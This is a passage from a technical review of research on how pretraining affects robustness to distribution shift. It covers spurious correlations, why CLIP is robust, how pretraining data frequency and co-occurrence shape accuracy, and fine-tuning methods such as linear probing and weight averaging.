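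Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a small dataset without the shortcut. They took photographs of women, used an image-editing model to switch their hair between blond and non-blond, and discarded any change outside the hair, so each original and its edited copy differed in almost nothing but hair colour. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on just 64 of these images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on such images were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more examples. Although the dataset contained no men, the pretrained model also generalised to men better than the models trained from scratch, because pretraining had supplied the variety that the 64 images lacked.

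But this doesn't show that 64 images are enough to teach the task, because the CLIP model probably had much of its skill beforehand. It started as a zero-shot classifier for "blond" and "non-blond", and training updated its weights just 16 times, each time using all 64 images. The editing also required the researchers to know exactly which feature should determine the label. Training on a simpler set of 64 photographs of women, balanced between blond and non-blond, also demonstrated the idea, though the edited pairs were more effective.

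*BiasFlow* (2026), which also uses the CelebA hair-colour task, points out that high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network's features no longer depend on the spurious attribute, because the final layer may just give that attribute little weight.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

An earlier study of language models seems to contradict both halves of the rule. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretraining can help against spurious correlations, but concluded that it does not enable extrapolation to unseen patterns.

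One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. The training data, MultiNLI, contain 393,000 sentence pairs, and when the two sentences share many words, the second usually follows from the first. A test called HANS breaks this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but does not imply it.

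| Model | Pretraining | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| ESIM | None | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB of text | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | About 160 GB of text | 89.1% | 77.1% |

These are plain accuracies, with no fitted line for comparison. Still, the two models without pretraining both score about 50% on HANS despite differing by ten points on MultiNLI, so the pretrained models' gains probably don't come from general skill alone.

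Tu and colleagues traced the gains to a few unusual training examples. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs, less than 0.2% of the data, in which the first sentence includes every word of the second but does not imply it. The researchers removed pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those that had the most words in common. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. The models also needed time to learn from the counterexamples. Their accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while their accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

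Pretraining helped much less on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The shortcut here is to treat questions made of the same words as paraphrases, which they usually are, though the training data include 247 counterexamples. On PAWS, a test of pairs whose words match but whose meanings differ, BERT-base scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% without. The PAWS pattern is harder to learn than the HANS one. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 HANS examples, every model quickly reached 100%, but the models struggled to reach 90% with the same number of PAWS examples.

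Training BERT on related tasks at the same time raised its PAWS score to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the 364,000 examples in the question data then lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. The gain therefore depended mostly on a few hundred examples.

In reply, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare these results with their own experiment in which 90% of images had a class-specific tint. They hypothesize that when counterexamples are very rare, a shift is close to out-of-support, and pretraining can help somewhat by extrapolating from the few that exist, though it still leaves the underlying bias in place.

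The reply is plausible, but it makes the rule harder to test. In the tint experiment, a tenth of the images lacked the class-specific tint, the same proportion of exceptions as in the paper's example of an in-support shift, the indoor cats and outdoor dogs. The paper gives no threshold for how rare counterexamples must be to make a shift "close to" out-of-support. Without one, any success of pretraining against a spurious correlation could count as extrapolation.

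Part of the disagreement is over the word "extrapolation". Tu and colleagues use it for cases where the training data contain no counterexamples and so favour the wrong answer. In the tint and flip experiments, the new feature was absent from the training data, which therefore favoured no answer. In the linear model, the data determine the weight on word overlap because overlap varies throughout MultiNLI, and removing the counterexamples only makes that weight more misleading. The data do not determine the weight on an unseen tint. A developer should therefore check whether the training data are uninformative about a feature or tie it to the wrong label, because pretraining has a better chance of helping in the first case.

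More recent evidence doesn't support a strict reading of the rule either. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for DeBERTa-v3, a later pretrained language model, than for BERT, and attributes the difference to improvements made since BERT. This too is a gain in plain accuracy. Yet *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), an audit of 194 models trained on images and text, claims that scaling alone does not mitigate bias.

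### Earlier and more favourable findings

Some earlier studies found larger benefits from pretraining, partly because they measured something different. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pretrained networks on small versions of the ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they made some classes much rarer than others in training. With the strongest imbalance, the error rate was 23.7% for a network trained from scratch and 8.0% for a pretrained one. The best of three methods designed for imbalance had an error rate of 19.7%.

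This is a shift in class proportions, for which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found almost no effective robustness. But Hendrycks and colleagues compared error rates, and the pretrained network's error was already much lower at the mildest imbalance, at 7.2% against 15.8% without pretraining. Strengthening the imbalance raised the error by 0.8 points with pretraining and 7.9 points without it. The smaller increase may be because the pretrained network needed fewer examples. The rarest class had only 250 images, compared with 5,000 per class in the full dataset. Pretraining can therefore be very useful when some classes are scarce, even if it adds no effective robustness where data are plentiful.

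Their other gains also came mostly from learning better from limited or faulty data. When they replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, pretraining cut the average error across all levels of corruption from 28.7% to 15.9%. A network trained from scratch for a long time memorises the wrong labels, whereas a pretrained one needs only brief fine-tuning. Pretraining also brought the networks' confidence closer to their accuracy, reducing the typical gap from 6.4 to 2.9 points.

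Pretraining raised accuracy on adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors, from 45.8% to 57.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 87%, so in this case a general improvement in accuracy can't explain the gain. But both pretraining and fine-tuning included adversarial images, so they were not an unfamiliar kind of input.

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tested 19 methods on six image datasets, training over 85,000 models. They built three kinds of shift: a spurious correlation, a feature value that is rare in the training data, and a feature value that is absent from it. Pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent method when a value was rare and among the best when it was absent. It also consistently improved results under spurious correlation, which looks like direct evidence against the rule.

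The design of the study by Wiles and colleagues explains some of the difference. They measured the percentage change in performance relative to a standard network, so their gains include any improvement in general accuracy. They also added varying numbers of uncorrelated examples to the correlated training data, which gave the models counterexamples to learn from, as in MultiNLI. Under spurious correlation, the best method generated copies of the training images with the irrelevant feature changed. This method acts directly on the bias and resembles the editing of hair colours in the CelebA experiment.

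The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Pretraining could greatly improve performance on the four sets of simple objects, but Wiles and colleagues report that it did not always help on the tumour slides and the wildlife photographs. Both of these datasets involve new settings, where pretraining has the most room to help under the rule.

The choice of pretrained model may account for part of this. Wiles and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared seven pretrained models on the tumour slides. With the same basic training method, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 85.5% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet images to 93.9% for a vision transformer pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection of 14 million.

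The choice of pretrained model also mattered under a spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 76.3% for a vision transformer pretrained on the smaller ImageNet collection and 88.5% for one of the same design pretrained on the larger collection. However, they drew equal numbers of images from each group during fine-tuning, which already removed the correlation from the training batches.

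## How far robustness depends on the pretraining data

In Liu and colleagues' comparison of two vision transformers, the larger ImageNet collection had both more images and more kinds of image, so the comparison doesn't show why the choice of pretraining data matters. Researchers have made several attempts to find the cause by studying CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. They chose CLIP because it did far better on shifted versions of ImageNet than earlier models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

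### How CLIP classifies without labelled examples

CLIP has two parts, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. The image encoder turns an image $x$ into features $\phi(x)$, and the text encoder turns a caption $t$ into a list of numbers of the same length, $\psi(t)$. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's introduction to the model, describes the training task: given an image, pick out the text that came with it from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimises

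$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{\phi(x_i)\cdot\psi(t_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\phi(x_i)\cdot\psi(t_j)/T}}$$

plus a matching term for finding the right image for each caption. $T$ is a scaling factor. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption, so the loss falls as each image's features align more closely with its own caption than with the others.

To use CLIP zero-shot, a user writes a caption $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and picks the class with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t_k)$. The caption features replace the final layer that a classifier normally learns from labelled examples.

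The largest CLIP model and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs have the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test but different accuracies on five shifted tests.

| Test | Images | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Close replication of ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches of the ImageNet classes | 25.2% | 60.2% |
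| ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row makes the difference look too large, because the ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that ResNet-50. Among the other rows, CLIP's lead is smallest on ImageNet-V2, the test most like ImageNet.

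OpenAI conjectured that ordinary models score misleadingly well on a benchmark because they are optimised for it. OpenAI had not trained CLIP for ImageNet, so CLIP's ImageNet score could not be inflated in this way. When the company fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted tests did not improve. This fits the conjecture, but CLIP also differs from ordinary ImageNet models in its training images, its use of captions and its loss, and any of these differences could explain its greater robustness.

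### Separating the images from the captions

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the wording of captions at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs. They ruled out size because earlier studies had found that more data of the same kind moves a model along the line rather than off it.

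To test the effect of language, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original title, description and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The name of the correct class appears in 94% of these texts. They then trained one network to match the images with their captions, as CLIP does, and another of the same design to predict the class labels.

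On most of the shifted tests, both networks followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues also tried starting with OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

A second experiment kept the images and removed most of the language. The researchers used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They started with a network trained on the images alone, by self-supervision. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and fine-tuned the network on the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class. The fine-tuned network was nearly as accurate as a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions, with 35.7% on ImageNet against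 37.9%, and an average of 18.8% under shift against 19.9%. Its effective robustness was also similar.

Changing the wording of the captions at test time made little difference. In over a hundred trials, some wordings increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, which mixing in random guesses also did. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone also gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that language helps mainly because captions let developers gather varied images without labelling them consistently.

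*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern across more models. Zero-shot CLIP models pretrained on web collections such as YFCC-15M and LAION-400M were robust to shifts from ImageNet, while those pretrained on the captioned ImageNet images were not. Zero-shot use alone therefore does not make a model robust.

These experiments are strong evidence that the images matter more than the captions or the loss, but weaker evidence about which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues credit a "more diverse" training distribution, but they compare ImageNet with YFCC and don't vary diversity on its own. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including that the reference test comes from ImageNet and not from YFCC. Given what Shi and colleagues found, part of YFCC's advantage may come from that choice of reference.

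### The amount and kind of pretraining data

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the properties of the pretraining data separately. They used a task from *WILDS* in which the model identifies 182 animal species in photographs from camera traps, which are cameras set off by passing animals. The shifted test uses cameras that supplied no training photographs. They chose this task because Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining improved robustness more on it than on any other natural shift they studied.

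They pretrained standard networks on altered versions of several image collections and fine-tuned each on about 129,000 camera-trap photographs. They scored the networks by macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

| Pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 5,000 images | About the same as with no pretraining |
| 25,000 images | Clearly higher than with no pretraining |
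| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower than with all 1,000 |
| ImageNet's classes merged into 5 | Lower again, but well above no pretraining |
| Objects only, instead of animals only (about 600,000 images each) | Roughly the same |
| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | The same |
| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Much lower, but above no pretraining |
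| 150,000 realistic images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Similar to the same number of photographs |

The comparison of objects and animals is the most surprising, because every image in the later task shows wildlife. Stray animals in the object photographs are unlikely to explain the result, since only 1.1% of a sample of 20,000 ImageNet images that experts had relabelled had both an animal and an object label. The pretraining images apparently did not need to show the same subjects as the task, although it helped if they looked like photographs rather than fractals.

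Ramanujan and colleagues kept the fine-tuning data fixed, varied only the pretraining data, and concluded that its quantity was the most important factor. The earlier finding about size, from Fang and colleagues, concerns models trained directly on more or less of the same data, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Adding pretraining images also seems to stop helping at some point. In a preliminary test, Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models, including OpenAI's, on the camera-trap photographs. All of them fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they had no further effective robustness on this task, even though OpenAI's pretraining collection was more varied than ImageNet and about 300 times as large.

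Generalising from one shift would be risky. The lines Miller and colleagues fitted for these photographs were among their looser fits, so small differences between pretraining sets could have gone unnoticed. Ramanujan and colleagues also point out that pretraining does not bring the same benefit for satellite images, and that in DomainNet, a benchmark of images in several styles, it does so only for certain pairs of styles. They leave open what the shifts that benefit have in common.

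### Removing images that resemble the test

CLIP's lead on sketches depends on its training images. It may have learned features from them that carry over to unfamiliar drawings, or they may have included sketches nearly identical to those in ImageNet Sketch. In the second case, ImageNet Sketch would be an out-of-support shift for the ResNet-101 but hardly a shift at all for CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found some support for the second explanation. About 3.1% of the test images in ImageNet Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in the ImageNet training set.

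For a broader measure, they calculated the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their CLIP features, which is 1 when the features point the same way. Accuracy rose with a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the neighbour was almost identical to the sketch.

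This correlation does not show that look-alike images cause the higher accuracy. A banana drawn in the usual way probably has more near neighbours on the web than one drawn oddly, and it may also be easier to recognise. The researchers therefore removed the look-alikes and trained CLIP again. For a test set $\mathcal{T}$, they dropped a training image $x$ whenever

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z) \quad \text{for some } t \in \mathcal{T}.$$

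If the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch has a similarity of 0.6, for example, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch must be removed. The remaining LAION images are no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is, but they still form a much larger collection.

Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the loss on the corresponding tests as marginal. They conclude that training images resembling the test images can't fully explain CLIP's performance. One possible weakness is that they also used a CLIP model to measure similarity, though they checked how much the choice of model mattered.

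In a related experiment, they removed images starting with those least similar to the test images. They could discard about half of a deduplicated LAION set of 199 million images without lowering accuracy, and they assembled a subset of 100 million that roughly matched the full set. But they chose those 100 million for their similarity to six tests based on ImageNet, so the discarded images may still be useful for other tasks.

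Later work by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), which removed whole visual domains instead of individual look-alikes, suggests the opposite. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that overlap between training and test data significantly affects CLIP's zero-shot performance.

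The two results are compatible. The first method removes only the images closest to the test sketches, so other drawings can stay in the training set. CLIP may have learned from these how lines on paper represent objects, and applied this to the test sketches. Removing a whole domain takes those drawings away too. The evidence therefore supports the claim that coverage of the test conditions explains much of CLIP's advantage, but not the stronger claim that CLIP succeeds only where it has seen near copies of the test images. The camera-trap experiments, where even pretraining on fractals helped a little, suggest that a model can transfer something to a domain it has never seen, though how much is an open question.

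### How often a concept appears

Whether a model has seen a concept at all is a crude measure of coverage, because web data contain millions of images of some objects and only a few of others. Wiedemer and colleagues build on work by Udandarao and colleagues (2024), who found that CLIP needs exponentially more pretraining data for linear gains in performance. In a simple version of this relationship, accuracy on a concept that occurs $f$ times in the pretraining data is

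$$\text{acc}(f) = a + b\log_{10} f.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $b$ is 10 points and that 1,000 examples of an object give 50% accuracy. Reaching 60% then takes 10,000 examples, and reaching 70% takes 100,000. Collecting more of everything is therefore an inefficient way to improve on rare objects. A medical image or an unusual piece of equipment may be so rare on the web that doubling the size of the collection would hardly improve accuracy on it.

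A model could partly avoid this problem by combining concepts it has learned separately. For example, it might recognise an elephant under an umbrella even if its training images never showed the two together. Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with two standard collections of captioned images, using a list of 945 objects named in the captions. For each CLIP model, they selected test examples whose objects had all occurred in that model's pretraining data, but never all together. The model had to find the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image, within its first ten results.

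When the models searched for images, they did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When they searched for captions, they did slightly worse on the new ones. In both cases, success rose with the average frequency of the objects in the example. The researchers used the geometric mean, which for $n$ objects is

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \big(f(o_1)\,f(o_2)\cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}.$$

Wiedemer and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it suits a model that has to recognise each object independently. If the chance of success is the product of the chances for the separate objects, poor recognition of one object lowers the chance of overall success. For two objects, one with a million images and the other with a hundred, the geometric mean is 10,000. Multiplying either count by ten raises the mean by the same factor, but that takes nine million more images of the common object and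 only 900 of the rare one. They therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur instead of just collecting more data.

The models didn't need pretraining data that covered each combination of objects, but they did need enough examples of each object, so their performance still depended on that data. Some of the "new" combinations may also have appeared in the pretraining data without being counted. An object counted as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an image-tagging model detected it, and captions often leave out objects in the background.

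### Biases inherited from pretraining

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reach a less favourable conclusion about combinations. They asked whether CLIP recognises a common object less well when it appears with something that rarely accompanies it on the web. To separate this from the rarity of the objects themselves, they used pointwise mutual information:

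$$\text{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \ln\frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that two words occur in the same caption, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. If each word appears in 1% of captions, both would appear in 1 caption in 10,000 by chance. If they appear together in 1 in 1,000, the PMI is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The PMI is negative when two words occur together less often than they would by chance.

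Qu and Xie generated images for 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and another object, whose PMI values spanned the full range in LAION-400M. They tested whether a CLIP model trained on that dataset could identify the ImageNet class. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four models to 13.4 for the largest.

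An image generator also learns from existing images, so it might draw unusual pairs less clearly. Qu and Xie report that the generated pictures of rare pairs looked realistic. They also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of the original size. With these edited photographs, the gap was 10 points and the correlation was 0.75, so the effect doesn't depend on generating the whole scene.

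Wiedemer and colleagues found so little difference between old and new combinations because their test was more lenient than Qu and Xie's. The correct answer only had to be among the first ten, and both objects in the image helped to identify it. In Qu and Xie's test, the second object was a distraction. A model that associates that object with another class may choose that class, even if it recognises the right one fairly well. CLIP may therefore be able to combine familiar objects while still relying on which objects usually appear together.

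Such reliance is a spurious correlation that the model learned from pretraining rather than from the fine-tuning data. Salman and colleagues found a similar case, in which a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was sensitive to tennis balls. A developer who checks only the fine-tuning data for shortcuts will miss those that come from pretraining.

Fine-tuning can remove an inherited bias in the form that the fine-tuning data counteract, but the bias can persist in other forms. When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs with objects pasted in, the gap on new photographs of this type fell from 10 points to 1. On the fully generated images, however, the relationship between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. The model had apparently learned to ignore pasted objects without learning to classify objects independently of their surroundings.

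Models built on CLIP can inherit the problem. LLaVA answers questions about images by passing CLIP's image features to a language model. Its accuracy on two question sets also rose with the PMI of the words in the question and answer, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62. When a question mentioned things that often occur together, LLaVA tended to answer "yes" whether or not that was correct.

### Tests outside ordinary web photographs

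If robustness comes largely from coverage, it should weaken on images that are scarce in the pretraining data. OpenAI reported an early example in CLIP, which learned to read text in images but recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a simple standard test on which people score 99.75%. OpenAI attributes this to CLIP generalising poorly to images that its pretraining data did not cover.

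*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had more effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet models on seven natural shifts, but generally no advantage on the study's other tests. A score averaged over natural shifts can therefore overstate how well a model will handle other changes.

More recent models do better on some unusual images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on difficult photographs, images with misleading words added, and generated pictures of animals. A typical prompt for a generated picture asked for two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. CLIP's accuracy on the generated pictures was 38.25%, with ten animals to choose from. The researchers had searched for prompts that made a classifier fail, so scores on these pictures are weak evidence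 of how often such failures occur in practice.

SigLIP2, a newer family trained on image–text pairs, was the most robust overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more diverse or better targeted training data may explain this. But SigLIP2 also uses a different loss from CLIP, and they did not retrain either model to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Fang and colleagues had done this kind of retraining for the original CLIP.

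## What fine-tuning does to pretrained features

Pretraining data largely determine a model's initial robustness, but fine-tuning can remove much of it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned the largest CLIP model on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted tests fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Accuracy improved on ImageNet-V2, a close replication of ImageNet, and fell on the other four.

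Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Their main models were pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. As the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet, their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 peaked and then fell to zero, but some remained at the end on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Their accuracy on the shifted test kept rising while effective robustness fell, unlike CLIP's, which dropped under shift.

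At its peak, the best of these models correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet images that every baseline model got wrong, or about a tenth of them. The researchers looked through the 237 images and found no pattern.

Forgetting the pretraining task does not appear to explain the loss of effective robustness. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy there while it learned CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, the model kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, but its effective robustness was no higher. They also tried keeping the original output classes and varying the difficulty of the training images, but neither preserved high effective robustness at high accuracy.

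### How features and final layer come apart

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation based on a two-layer linear network. The first layer, a matrix $B$, turns an input $x$ into $k$ features. The final layer $v$ weights those features, so the prediction is $v^\top B x$. Pretraining supplies $B$, while $v$ is new and starts at zero or at random values.

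Fine-tuning reduces the squared error $(y - v^\top B x)^2$ by changing both layers at once. For one training example, each step changes $B$ in proportion to

$$(y - v^\top B x)\, v\, x^\top.$$

If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$ and no fine-tuning step changes its features $Bu$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear model also did not change in unseen directions, but here all directions share the final layer. Fine-tuning fits the training data by changing both that layer and the features of the training inputs. The final layer's weights therefore fit the changed features, but they are also applied to features that never changed.

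For example, suppose the correct rule is $y = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and pretraining has found exactly the right feature, $B = (0.6, 0.8)$. The correct final weight is then 5. Every reference input is $(1, 0)$, and its answer is 3.

- Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed and solves $0.6v = 3$, which gives $v = 5$. For the new input $(0, 1)$ it predicts $5 \times 0.8 = 4$, which is correct.
- Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes $v$ together with the first entry of $B$. With very small steps, it ends at $v \approx 1.68$ and $B \approx (1.78, 0.8)$. The reference input still gets the right answer, 3, but $(0, 1)$ gets $1.68 \times 0.8 \approx 1.34$ instead of 4.

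Stopping early would not help, because $v$ climbs from 0 to 1.68 and never comes near 5.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for training inputs that leave enough directions uncovered. At every time $t$ during fine-tuning, the expected squared error $L(t)$ on shifted inputs satisfies

$$\sqrt{L(t)} \ge \sqrt{\sigma}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w\rVert)}{(1 + \lVert w\rVert)^2} - \varepsilon\right).$$

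Here $w$ is the correct overall rule, and $\sigma$ is the smallest mean square of the shifted inputs along any direction. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly the pretrained features respond to directions missing from the training data. The error in those features is at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varphi$ measures how far the final layer's starting weights are from the correct ones.

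If the features are good but the final layer starts out wrong, fine-tuning leaves some error under shift however long it runs. The final layer would have to reach its correct weights to be right in the unseen directions, but moving that far would change the features of the training inputs enough to cause errors on them. Linear probing has no error when the features are perfect. If the features are poor, $\varepsilon$ outweighs the first term and the bound is uninformative.

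The comparison with probing assumes that a single rule built on the same features is correct on both distributions. It therefore applies to unfamiliar inputs, such as images with a new stain, but not to a spurious correlation in the labelled data.

### Probing first, then fine-tuning

The bound suggests that giving the final layer a better start would help. Developers first train only the final layer (probing), then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, probing gives $v = 5$, which already brings the error on the reference data to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning can still correct them, but less error remains to correct.

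Kumar and colleagues tested all three procedures on deep networks, using six reference datasets and ten shifted tests.

| Procedure | Average reference accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted tests. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, both close replications of the reference data. Most of the seven-point gap between the averages comes from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a test that moves from sketches to other styles of image. On the last of these, probing scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. On the other five tests it won, probing led by about six points or less.

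The networks also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of reference images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Probing before fine-tuning made both changes about 20 times smaller. The mechanism fits deep networks only loosely, though, because the theory predicts no movement in directions absent from training, and the features of shifted images moved almost as much as those of reference images.

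The result also depends on good features, so a developer can't assume that freezing them is the safer choice. When Kumar and colleagues switched to an older pretrained model, with ImageNet accuracy 10% worse, full fine-tuning beat linear probing under shift on the same animal data, by 71% to 66%. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a model across six training domains, and found that linear probing had the lowest accuracy under shift (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). The quality of the features may explain why probing did worse there.

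Probing before fine-tuning can improve accuracy under shift but make a network worse in other ways. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization*, fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL10, another set of small photographs. Probing and then fine-tuning gave the best accuracy under shift, 86.6% against 84.3% for plain fine-tuning. But the resulting network was less accurate on corrupted images, 69.0% against 74.7%, and its confidence was further from its actual accuracy. It was also much worse at recognising inputs unlike anything in the task. They recovered most of this loss by perturbing the features adversarially during probing and randomly altering the images during fine-tuning.

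### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues let fine-tuning run as usual and then partly undo it. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with those of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the zero-shot model and $\alpha = 1$ the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either.

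| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| New final layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beats both of the models it combines on both measures. This is surprising, because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starts usually gives a network no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays in a region where error remains low along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

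When only the final layer has changed, averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models is the same as averaging their outputs, which makes the benefit easier to trace. The two models often make different mistakes. The fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model is more confident on shifted images, so the average tends to follow whichever does better on a given image.

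The method also helped on data where zero-shot CLIP was weak. On the satellite images and camera-trap photographs from *WILDS*, the zero-shot model scored below 30%, yet averaging raised performance under distribution shift by 3.5 and 6.2 points over fine-tuning alone. However, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on partly masked photographs and found that an even mix, with $\alpha$ near 0.5, was no longer close to optimal, perhaps because the fine-tuned weights were no longer in the same region of weight space as the pretrained model's.

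*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied weight averaging to language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. The aim was to combine the varied answers a model gives early in training with the accuracy it reaches later, rather than to make it robust to distribution shift.

### When the final layer is at fault

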